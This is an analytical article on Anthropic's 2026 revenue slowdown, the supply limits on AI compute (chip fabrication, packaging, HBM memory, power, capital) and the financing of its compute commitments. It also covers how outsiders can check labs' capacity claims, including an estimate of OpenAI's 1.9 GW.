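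If the whole increase went to customers instead, each dollar of new serving capacity came with only $1.26 of added revenue, less than a fifth of the earlier average. Anthropic would then have bought far more capacity than its customers needed, or paid far too much for it. Outsiders can't tell which case is right because Anthropic hasn't published the quarterly split.

Training also takes time to bring in revenue. Given the six-month delay that Rao described, part of the second quarter's jump in sales came from training that Anthropic paid for in 2025, and the research it paid for in the summer of 2026 will bring in money mainly in early 2027. Comparing a quarter's revenue with the same quarter's compute spending therefore makes a company look less efficient whenever it increases its research budget.

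### When Anthropic's growth slowed

The third quarter is a useful test of the companies' case because Anthropic had much more compute than before. Its revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%, and the revenue it added fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

Anthropic's run-rate figures show more precisely when the change happened. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of consumption fees by 13, then adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). The run rate is therefore roughly recent monthly revenue, annualized. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts the July figure of $65 billion to about $5.4 billion a month.

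| Period in 2026 | Run-rate revenue | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to May | $9 billion to $47 billion | 40–50% |
| May to July | $47 billion to $65 billion | 11–17% |
| August and September | $65 billion to about $71 billion | about 5% |
| October | about $71 billion to $81 billion | 14% |

The figures are ranges because Anthropic did not say on which day in May it passed $47 billion. The September figure is Ehsan's calculation, but it fits the accounts. If July's revenue was $5.4 billion, revenue must have grown by about 4% a month in August and September to bring the quarter to $16.956 billion.

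Most of the slowdown had therefore happened by early summer. Growth was certain to slow somewhat, since no company could keep up the spring's pace for long, but it slowed just as Anthropic was getting more chips. If compute had been the main limit on revenue in the spring, we would expect Colossus 1 to have kept growth high for at least a few months.

A smaller slowdown followed in August and September but reversed in October. Writing before the October figure was available, Blodget (2026) suggested in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that the cause could be a seasonal dip, an inability to keep up with demand, or weaker growth in spending as companies moved some work to cheaper Chinese models.

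### Testing the explanations

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. This suggests that a shortage of chips did not cause the dip, since in a shortage Anthropic should have been turning away paying customers and had little reason to reduce prices.

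There is some evidence that compute was scarce. Anthropic warned of tight capacity in August and tightened Claude Code's weekly limit in September, though the limit affected only subscribers, who provide about a fifth of revenue. Anthropic may also have given most of its new chips to research, which could have left customers short of compute despite the 77% rise in compute spending. In that case, however, Anthropic would have chosen to let sales slow.

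Competition should lead customers to switch to a rival without changing their total AI spending much. The unpopular models that Mowshowitz blamed, Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, could help explain the slowdown from May onwards. OpenAI's Astra came out only in early September, after the slowdown had begun.

Spending had already dipped by then. SaaStr uses data from Ramp, a corporate-card company, on more than 85,000 US businesses. Among the 1% that spend most on AI, spending per employee fell 13% in August and rose 11.7% in September. The figures cover all AI suppliers, so a customer switching from Anthropic to OpenAI at a similar price would not have lowered them.

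Ramp's September figures do fit stronger competition. The share of businesses paying OpenAI rose by 1.12 percentage points to 40.6%, while Anthropic's rose by 0.25 points to 43.8%. But the top 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on the two labs, so the number of customers matters less than what the largest ones do. OpenAI's revenue was also well below what the market expected at the end of September, which makes it less likely that Anthropic's biggest customers moved to OpenAI en masse.

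Mowshowitz also mentions data retention, the terms on which a company keeps what its customers send. Anthropic discusses problems with Fable's terms in its prospectus. If these problems mattered much, Fable sales should have been weak among customers with strict confidentiality rules, such as banks and law firms, while Opus sales held up. Anthropic doesn't publish revenue by model, so outsiders can't check this. A dispute over terms also wouldn't normally cause a dip in August and a recovery in October, unless the terms changed in between.

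The timing fits a seasonal dip much better. People take holidays in August and come back in September, and Ramp's heaviest spenders followed that pattern. The size of the dip is harder to explain. SaaStr calculates that Anthropic would have needed about 8% more revenue in the third quarter to add as much as it had in the second. The December holidays reduce use by around 20% for two weeks, which lowers the quarter's total by about 3%. To explain the shortfall, the August dip would have to be about two and a half times as large.

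But the $600 million of price reductions and discounts accounts for about two fifths of the gap, so seasonality doesn't have to explain all of it. The remainder is roughly 5% of the quarter's revenue, which a long August slowdown could plausibly explain, along with some effect from competition.

Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the slowdown mainly to falling prices for top models. If so, customers' token use should have kept growing while their bills grew slowly. 赵 describes Ramp data that fit this, with use growing quickly while spending is flat or falling, and attributes the pattern to the growing share of open models.

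But the effect on Anthropic's own prices was too small to explain the whole dip. Even if the entire $600 million came in August and September, adding it back would raise growth in those months to only about 8% a month, well below the rate before and after. Falling prices also don't explain the faster growth in October, unless cheaper tokens had by then led customers to use a lot more of them. A lasting move to Chinese models fits that growth even less well.

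A few large customers could also have caused much of the dip. The top five provided about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months, according to Sacra. If they cut their spending by a fifth, total revenue would fall by 5%, enough to offset a month's growth at the August and September rate. Anthropic also estimates that customers who broke its rules provided 5% to 7% of revenue in those nine months, so closing many of their accounts at once would have affected revenue much like weak demand.

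The size of October's rebound depends partly on the short 28-day window used to measure it. If one of the four weeks was 20% busier than the others, the consumption part of the run rate would be 5% higher than in a normal month. A 14% rise is too large for one good week to explain. The rise would be consistent with a chip shortage if a large batch of capacity went into service around the start of the month, but Anthropic has not published its delivery dates.

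## What limits the supply of compute: chips, memory, power or money

A lab usually has to order a large batch of chips at least a year before receiving it. Its suppliers have to make the processors and the memory, join them together, build them into servers, and put the servers in a building with enough electricity. A delay at any stage holds up everything after it, however much the other stages can produce.

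### From silicon to a running server

TSMC makes the processors by printing circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. It names each generation of its manufacturing process by a size in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July that a new generation takes five to seven years to develop, equip and bring to full production (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Adding a factory for an existing process takes much less time. In October TSMC announced an extra 3-nanometre plant in Tainan and said it would start volume production in the first half of 2028 (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026). TSMC also expects its yearly output of 2-nanometre chips to double in 2027 (郑, *台积电季度净利润创新高*, 2026).

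Packaging joins each processor to its memory. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between the two, so TSMC's CoWoS method places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip components explorer* explains.

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked on top of one another. Its bandwidth limits how fast an AI chip can generate an answer. Only a few companies make HBM, including SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, according to Epoch AI. HBM is a special form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, so these companies can make more HBM by making less ordinary DRAM.

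Server makers then assemble the packaged chips into racks. The racks need a data centre, which takes one to two years to build. Cape Fear Advisors reports that TeraWulf, a data-centre developer, recorded a lease of about 401 megawatts for Anthropic in July and will deliver the capacity across 2027 and 2028. A large new grid connection can take longer than the building, often several years in the parts of the United States with the most data centres.

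The table combines these lead times with recent growth figures. The forecasts for memory, buildings and power come from SK Hynix's finance chief, as reported in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). The packaging figure comes from the research firm TrendForce, cited in TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*.

| Stage | Lead time | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fabrication | over a year for another plant, 5–7 years for a new process | 2-nanometre output to double in 2027 |
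| Packaging | usually less than for a wafer plant | supply gap to shrink from about 20% to 10% during 2026 |
| Memory | SK Hynix effectively sold out through 2029 | DRAM market to grow by around 25% in 2027 |
| Servers | 3–6 months from the sale of a chip to its use | computing power of chips sold growing about 2.5-fold a year |
| Building | 1–2 years | cloud companies' capital spending to grow over 60% in 2027 |
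| Grid connection | often several years in busy US markets | cloud companies' secured power to grow over 100% in 2027 |

These growth rates measure different things, so the slowest-growing input is not necessarily the bottleneck. A 25% rise in total DRAM, for example, can include a much larger rise in the DRAM used in AI chips.

### Why the bottleneck moves

Suppose packaging lines can handle 100 chips this year and memory makers can supply enough for 120. Packaging limits the industry to 100 chips, so TSMC doubles packaging capacity every year, while memory supply grows by 50% a year. Next year there is packaging for 200 chips but memory for only 180, so memory becomes the bottleneck. A year later there is packaging for 400 chips and memory for 270, which leaves about a third of the packaging capacity unused.

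Epoch AI identifies chip packaging as the first major bottleneck between 2024 and 2026, lasting from late 2024 to early 2025. It found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its most advanced processor production. They could still get more processor wafers by outbidding phone makers, but there were almost no other buyers to outbid for packaging and HBM.

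The spare wafer capacity won't last long either. If AI chips' use of advanced wafers doubled every year and TSMC added no capacity, their share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 96% in 2028. TSMC is adding capacity, but capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Wei said in October that he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded.

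TechSoda argues that the bottleneck moved from packaging to HBM during the first half of 2026, but in July Wei said packaging was still "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a competing method called EMIB-T because it would ease some of the demand on TSMC. Packaging can be improving quickly and still hold some customers back while a gap of 10% to 20% remains. Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* (2026) also reports a tight supply of substrates, the boards under the packaged chips, but Borecraft is a small technology blog, so this is weak evidence.

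Wafers, like the labs' tokens, are also scarce partly because of how they are priced. TSMC's Wei joked in July that he would like to raise prices four- or fivefold, but said his customers could not survive it. Instead, the company works with customers to allocate wafers among different kinds of chip.

### The memory shortage

Memory makers have raised their prices a lot, and they still report a shortage. SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 328% from a year earlier to 104.6 trillion won, and its operating profit rose 632% to 83.33 trillion won, or $62.8 billion (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Its operating margin was 80%, compared with 58.7% at TSMC.

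By these figures, SK Hynix's operating costs rose 1.6-fold, from about 13 trillion won to 21 trillion, while its revenue rose 4.3-fold. If the amount of memory it sold grew as fast as its costs, the average price rose about 2.6-fold. Part of that rise reflects a shift to more expensive products, but because revenue grew so much faster than costs, the company is mostly charging more for what it makes.

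Demand remains high at those prices. On 28 October the company said it had long-term agreements with 14 large customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Including orders still under negotiation, its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, and customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could supply, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. Nam reports that the company expects the shortage to last through 2030.

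Sellers have good reason to describe their products as scarce, and buyers who expect a shortage often ask for more than they need. SK Hynix takes deposits under its long-term agreements, so those orders are a more reliable sign of demand than the requests it has received for twice its supply.

Better evidence that memory is scarce is that some customers are considering HBM stacks with eight layers instead of twelve. A manufacturer can build ten twelve-layer stacks or fifteen eight-layer stacks from 120 memory chips, so the shorter stacks can supply 50% more AI chips. Each AI chip gets less memory, though newer memory chips hold more. If each new layer held a third more, an eight-layer stack would have 89% of the capacity of the old twelve-layer one. Customers would have little reason to accept the extra design work and lower capacity if memory were easy to get.

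SK Hynix's forecasts for 2027 suggest that memory will remain tight. It expects the power secured by cloud companies to more than double and their spending to grow by over 60%, while the DRAM market grows by around 25%. AI can get more than its share of that growth by taking memory from other products. For example, if data centres used half of all DRAM and total supply grew 25%, they could have 2.5 times as much as before by taking everyone else's share. After that, their supply could grow only as fast as the total. Wei said in July that rising component prices were already hurting makers of consumer products.

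New factories will add memory supply slowly. SK Hynix's M15X plant will reach full capacity at the end of 2026, followed by its first plant at Yongin. According to 董, the company warned that more investment and factories don't necessarily increase supply, because HBM takes more resources to make and finer processes no longer add as much memory per wafer as they used to.

### Whether American power is a serious limit

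People who regard power as a serious limit point to how long it takes to get a grid connection. A utility may need new lines, transformers and power stations before it can connect a site that uses as much electricity as a city, and it must also be able to serve households during a heatwave. AI companies' choice of partners reflects this difficulty. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, three of the companies building data centres for Anthropic's use, started out as bitcoin miners. They already had sites with large power connections, which are the hardest thing for an AI company to get quickly.

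The opposing view starts from the fact that electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost. A data centre drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost about $700 million at 8 cents each. The Information's *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, which is paid partner content, cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion to build. Spread over six years, the lifetime that lenders commonly assume for the chips, this is more than $8 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total yearly cost by only about 8%.

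A company would rather pay double for electricity than leave its chips idle for a year. It can install gas turbines on site, as xAI did in Memphis when the grid could not supply enough power in time. It can also install batteries, or agree to use less power during the few hours a year when the grid is most strained, so that the utility can connect it without building as much new capacity.

But money buys power quickly only if equipment is available. Manufacturers of large gas turbines have several years of orders to fill, and permits also take time. If every data centre tries to avoid the grid by buying turbines, they will have to wait for turbines instead of grid connections.

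The newest evidence comes from TSMC, which compares chip supply directly with the other possible limits. Wei said in July that the company was checking the progress of data centres, down to their locations and racks, so that its chips would not end up in storage. By October it had sent a team to the United States to look at power supply and construction. 박 reports that TSMC concluded demand for chips exceeded supply, even after allowing for power and customers' finances.

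TSMC benefits when demand looks strong, but its judgement that power is not the real limit is more credible than a sales forecast, because it plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on capacity in 2026 and would lose a lot if it were wrong. That judgement applies to the chips TSMC can make over the next year or two. It is of little use for predicting 2030, when there may be far more chips to power. SK Hynix's forecast of secured power is weaker evidence, since contracted power can arrive late.

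In 2027, power looks more likely to delay particular data centres than to limit the industry's total compute. A lab can still run short if its own site opens late.

### The view that capital is the real limit

Anyone with enough money can outbid others for memory and build their own power station. The Information's partner piece therefore presents capital as the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 GW by 2030, which could require close to $7 trillion of investment.

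The people quoted in the piece sell computing capacity and have to borrow to build it. Their remarks support a narrower claim, that builders can raise money fairly easily if they have a financially strong customer but struggle without one. Charles Fisher, finance chief of the cloud company Lambda, said lenders worried that chips would lose their value quickly and that demand depended on a handful of huge customers. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave, another cloud company, said capital markets would always finance a project backed by a contract with a financially strong customer. Nebius, a competitor, can borrow on the strength of Meta's credit because Meta has agreed to take any of its GPUs that Nebius doesn't sell.

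Fisher also described the difficulty as sometimes "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem". Customers can appear within months, while a data centre takes years to build. A builder may have to secure a site, a customer and a loan at the same time, when each party would like the others to commit first.

Anthropic is a good test of whether lenders will finance a young AI company. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected to that plan. Lenders had agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in spring 2026.

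### Borrowing against future rent

Most of this debt, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A separate company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money from investors led by funds that Apollo manages. It buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt, and the racks serve as collateral. The investors release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never lend far ahead of the collateral.

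Broadcom backs $30 billion of the debt. It helps make the TPUs and earns more when Google's customers use more of them. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then pays the protected investors what they are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Backed by Broadcom | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
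| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

The B investors depend on Anthropic's payments and whatever the racks would fetch in a sale, and they charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 investors. Epoch AI notes that Broadcom backs A2 and that A2 is also repaid earlier, so the difference is an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise and probably overstates it.

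The rates roughly indicate how risky investors thought Anthropic was. An extra 2.75 percentage points a year would compensate a lender for an additional 1-in-36 chance each year of losing everything, or a 1-in-18 chance of losing half. Investors usually also want some extra return for taking on risk, so they probably thought the chance was lower.

Broadcom's backing would save Anthropic little if the same investors had been willing to lend the whole amount at 8.5% without it. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years in equal yearly instalments costs about $8.2 billion a year at 6% and $8.8 billion at 8.5%, a difference of 7%. But investors who lent $4.5 billion might not have lent about eight times as much on the same terms, so Broadcom's promise may have mattered mainly because it made such a large loan possible.

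The data centres use a similar arrangement. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity. They will rent it to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which will supply it to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

| Site | Main developer | Capacity | Debt | Debt per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 billion |
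| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 billion |

The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75% interest even with Google's support, probably because the building could be late. Google's support takes effect only when the lease begins, so until then investors rely on TeraWulf to finish construction. In return for its support, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

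The two kinds of loan add up to about $45 billion per gigawatt, close to Huang's estimate of the full cost, so lenders have been willing to finance most of it.

### How far the financing can grow

Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the near-term limit on frontier compute. It argues that if Anthropic's suppliers could raise nearly $50 billion when Anthropic was much smaller, larger labs should be able to finance much larger projects. Each loan that performs well also gives later lenders a record to judge by. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone hope to support more than 20 GW for frontier labs through 2028.

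If each of the 20 GW in that plan needed as much backing as the first, Broadcom would have to guarantee about $580 billion. Lenders would presumably doubt its guarantee long before it reached that size. The financing can grow that much only if other financially strong companies share the guarantees or investors become willing to lend without them.

The guarantee and the collateral would also both be weaker if demand for AI fell, which is when Anthropic is most likely to stop paying. Many companies would be trying to sell used racks at once, and Broadcom would be selling fewer new chips just as it had to pay out on its guarantee. Lenders would be better protected if Anthropic failed for reasons of its own, such as a bad model, while other companies still wanted the racks.

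Conditions have also changed since August. Asian chip shares fell sharply in October amid worries about rising interest rates and whether AI companies could keep financing their investments. SK Hynix cited volatile markets when it stopped considering a share sale by its subsidiary Solidigm. Epoch AI's evidence is strongest for loans already made, and new borrowers may have to pay more.

### $900 billion of promises

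Anthropic's direct obligations are much larger than the debt in Epoch AI's study. Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November reports $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The previous version reported $895.4 billion. Anthropic has to pay for some of this capacity even if it goes unused.

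Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of the total in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. Its run-rate revenue at the end of October was $81 billion. If revenue stayed at that level, the commitments would take 87% of it, before salaries and other expenses. According to the filing, the commitments will cost $451.6 billion through the end of 2030. If that sum includes the first year's payments, Anthropic will owe an average of $117 billion a year from October 2027. Compute took 58% of revenue in the third quarter. To keep it at that share, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, roughly two and a half times October's run rate.

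Anthropic's customers have committed to far less. By June 2026 they had signed contracts worth about $10.8 billion in future revenue, Kahn reports, and many can reduce their use or leave with little notice. Anthropic has been offering businesses lower token prices if they accept multi-year contracts with fixed minimum spending. This shifts some of the risk to them, but Anthropic gives up some revenue.

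Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to decline. It also plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini, which would make it less dependent on landlords but leave it with more of the construction risk.

Some of the best-known deals are less firm than their headline figures suggest. SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes payments of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $45 billion in all, but Anthropic may pay much less because of the 90-day exit clause. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that in the Amazon deal of April 2026, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years and secured up to 5 GW. At Huang's $50 billion per gigawatt, 5 GW would cost $250 billion to build. Amazon's own chips are probably cheaper than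 Nvidia's, but Anthropic will most likely still either spend well over $100 billion or receive less than 5 GW.

Amazon also agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion. The investment helps Anthropic buy more from Amazon, but if Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose both its investment and a customer. The third large deal of that spring, for about 3.5 GW of TPUs from Google and Broadcom, delivers its capacity between 2027 and 2031. Much of what Anthropic ordered while it was short of chips will therefore arrive in market conditions that nobody can yet predict.

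Dario Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic had checked that it could meet its obligations in a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. Its cash would also cover the shortfall in a bad year. If revenue were 20% below October's run rate, it would come to $65 billion, $6 billion less than the year's commitments, and Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. A slump that lasted until 2029 would be far harder to survive, because the commitments grow every year.

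### From shortage to surplus

A surplus of chips could develop even while AI use is growing. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and customers want 300 next year, so manufacturers have to ship 200 new units. Expecting demand to triple again, to 900, they build enough factories to ship 600 the year after. If demand instead grows by half, from 300 to 450, customers need only 150 new units. Three quarters of the factory capacity then has no orders, even though people are using 50% more AI.

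Optimistic orders make the error larger. Wei said he believed each customer's estimate of the chips it would need, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If three labs each sincerely expect to win half of a market worth 100 units, they will order 150 units in total. At least one lab will win less than it expected, and TSMC has to guess how far demand will fall short of the total ordered.

Suppliers try to lower the risk of a glut by building in stages. SK Hynix is finishing the shells of new factories early but will open their clean rooms, the dust-free halls where it makes chips, one part at a time and install equipment as demand develops. Supply will therefore respond less quickly if the shortage continues. Newer buyers may be less careful. According to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*, startups that used to resell rented capacity are starting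 to buy chips because they can't rent enough. They will still own those chips if capacity becomes plentiful.

The memory industry has been through such cycles many times. SK Hynix, which had an 80% margin in 2026, made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023 after customers cut orders and used up their stocks. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, sees long-term contracts replacing that pattern, at least for now. If demand falls, however, these contracts move the loss from the memory maker to the customers who promised to buy.

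People who expect an AI glut often compare it with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Phone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, partly because of a widely repeated but false claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Traffic was roughly doubling each year. After two years, a network built for the claimed rate would have had nearly 40 times the capacity it needed.

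Better equipment worsened the surplus by soon letting each strand of fibre carry many times more data. By 2002 companies were using only a small fraction of the fibre they had laid, prices had collapsed, and Global Crossing and WorldCom were bankrupt. Falling costs per AI task could similarly lead to a surplus of chips if customers don't find enough new uses for them.

The comparison with the fibre boom is weaker on current use. Most of the fibre carried no traffic during the boom, whereas AI companies have been fully using many of their chips and paying extra to rent more. The comparison would be stronger if the capacity due in 2027 and later sat idle.

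Chips also age much faster than fibre. As Fisher pointed out, the cable industry built networks to last for decades. The unused fibre of 2002 later carried video and cloud services. A chip left idle for three years has lost much of its value by the time customers need it, so its owner can't just wait for demand to catch up. Labs can still run experiments on spare chips, but those experiments don't bring in immediate revenue.

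## How far outsiders can check the claims

Public evidence about compute is good on finances, patchy on chips and very thin on unmet demand, the subject of most of the argument. Anthropic discloses in its prospectus how much computing capacity it has promised to buy, but outsiders can't look up how many of its chips were busy at a given time or how many paying customers it turned away.

### From filed accounts to anonymous reports

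The table ranks the main kinds of evidence, starting with those that are easiest to check or most costly to falsify.

| Evidence | Reason to trust it | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's filed accounts | Auditors check annual figures, and investors can sue over false ones | Revenue, compute spending, commitments | How many chips the money bought, or what they did |
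| Suppliers' filings | The same legal risks, and a separate set of books | Payments from large customers | How a customer used the chips |
| Satellite images and permits | Anyone can examine the same site | Buildings, cooling and power equipment | Who uses the chips and how busy they are |
| Chip sales estimates | They rely largely on chipmakers' accounts | Roughly how much compute the world has bought | Which chips are running, and for whom |
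| Service status pages | Customers would notice a hidden outage | When a service failed and for how long | Whether a lack of chips was the cause |
| Company posts | A false figure could damage the company's reputation | Facts the company chooses to publish | Facts it leaves out |
| Leaks and anonymous reports | Journalists may have seen documents or asked several people | Refused orders and internal plans | Whether the source left something out |

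Even filed figures can be hard to interpret. Forlini found $542 billion to $567 billion of future compute spending in Anthropic's October prospectus, while Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. They probably counted different things, since adding $125.2 billion of rent for Anthropic's planned data centres and up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX capacity would bring Forlini's total to about $790 billion to $810 billion. Anthropic also warned on the prospectus cover that the information was incomplete and could change.

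Financial accounts report compute in dollars, which can't be converted into a number of chips without knowing the price. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.863 billion. That would rent about 3 million H100-equivalents around the clock at $1.50 an hour each, or about 1.8 million at $2.50. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* compares this quarterly bill with spending of $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's computing capacity may have grown faster or more slowly than its spending, depending on how the price it paid an hour for each chip changed.

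Outsiders can use a supplier's accounts to check whether a deal has produced working capacity. Meta agreed in 2025 to buy $14.2 billion of computing from CoreWeave through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, only two customers each provided more than 10% of CoreWeave's $2 billion in revenue, and Epoch AI thinks they were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta paid at most $200 million that quarter, about a third of the full rate, and most of the capacity it had ordered was probably not yet running.

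Satellite images let analysts count cooling units and follow construction, and permits often list generators and other power equipment. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana had 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A separate Epoch AI listing puts the campus at about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 GW of power, presumably at a later stage of construction. But images can't show how heavily the chips are used, so Colossus 1 would have looked much the same from above at 11% utilisation as at 40%.

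Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* describes a database of global chip sales that combines financial reports with company disclosures. These figures show how much buyers are willing to spend on chips, but buyers can be wrong about future demand.

Status pages are closer to what customers experience. In April 2026, *The Compute Crunch* by saanyaojha contrasted Anthropic's uptime of about 99% with the 99.99% that people expect of major internet services. Over a 30-day month, that means about 7.2 hours of downtime rather than about four minutes. But overloaded chips and software faults can cause identical outages, and a service can be up all month while its rate limits reject thousands of requests.

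Some figures come only from the companies' own posts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have disclosed its power capacity over time. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Safety work took about 6% of research compute in the week of 13–20 July, and research driven by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Because these are shares of research compute alone, outsiders can't work out from them how much of Anthropic's total compute goes to customers.

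Leaks are the hardest evidence to check, but they often cover the facts that companies most want to keep private. The most detailed account of a lab refusing a large order, which describes Google's limit on Meta, came from unnamed sources. The main estimate of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, 1.4 GW, comes from a leaked memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI benefits if investors think its rival is short of compute, and it may not have known the true figure.

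### Checking OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

Outsiders can partly check the capacity of about 1.9 GW that OpenAI's Friar reported for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, so Epoch AI works from power and spending instead.

The conversion starts with the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other computing equipment.

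| Nvidia chip | Power per chip | Speed in H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 (Hopper generation) | 1,453 watts | 1 | 1,453 watts |
| GB200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,090 watts | 2.53 | 826 watts |
| Three Hoppers for every two Blackwells | | | about 1,060 watts |

The mixture in the last row is roughly what Epoch AI assumes for OpenAI. At 1,060 watts per H100-equivalent, 1.9 GW could run about 1.8 million of them. Epoch AI's full model, which also includes older chips and allows for errors in the power figure, gives a median of 1.74 million, or about 1,100 watts each.

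The next step is to ask whether OpenAI spent a believable amount on that many chips. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was about $16 billion. If its stock grew by the same number of chips each month, from 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million, the average was 1.05 million:

1.05 million chips × 8,760 hours = 9.2 billion chip-hours

$16 billion ÷ 9.2 billion chip-hours = $1.74 per chip-hour

SemiAnalysis surveys from August 2025 imply market prices of $1.30 to $1.60 an hour per H100-equivalent on a long contract. One-year H100 rentals cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024. OpenAI was probably paying under contracts signed in different years, and its cloud bill may have included services such as storage, so a price of $1.74 an hour is about what we would expect.

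This check would catch a large exaggeration but not a modest one. If OpenAI had claimed twice as much capacity at both dates, the same spending would imply a price of 87 cents an hour, well below the market. But at prices between $1.30 and $2.20 an hour, $16 billion could pay for an average of 830,000 to 1.4 million chips.

The result also depends on when the chips arrived. If OpenAI's stock of chips grew by the same percentage each month, more of the growth came late in the year, so it averaged only 900,000 and the implied price rises to $2.03.

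Epoch AI ran a more careful version of the check in the other direction, estimating the number of chips from spending and rental prices. It got 1.64 million for the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million it got from power. The two estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 506,000 chips from spending and 384,000 from power.

Nvidia's annual report offers some evidence from outside OpenAI. Nvidia said that one "AI research and deployment company", the phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia gave no amount, so the report shows that OpenAI was a very large user but doesn't confirm the 1.9 GW.

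### Where the estimate could be wrong

| Possible error | Effect on the estimate of 1.7 million |
|---|---|
| OpenAI used only Hopper chips, or only Blackwells | 1.3 million or 2.3 million |
| Chips took more or less time to install than Epoch AI assumed | 1.4 million to 2.0 million |
| The 1.9 GW included cooling and other building power | as low as 1.0 million |
| Microsoft's chips running OpenAI models should count too | up to 2.2 million |

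OpenAI almost certainly used a mix of chips, so the extremes in the first row are very unlikely. The delay between sale and use matters because Nvidia only began selling Blackwells around the end of 2024. If chips take six months to install instead of six weeks, OpenAI had fewer Blackwells running at the end of 2025, and each gigawatt provided less computing power. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks during that year.

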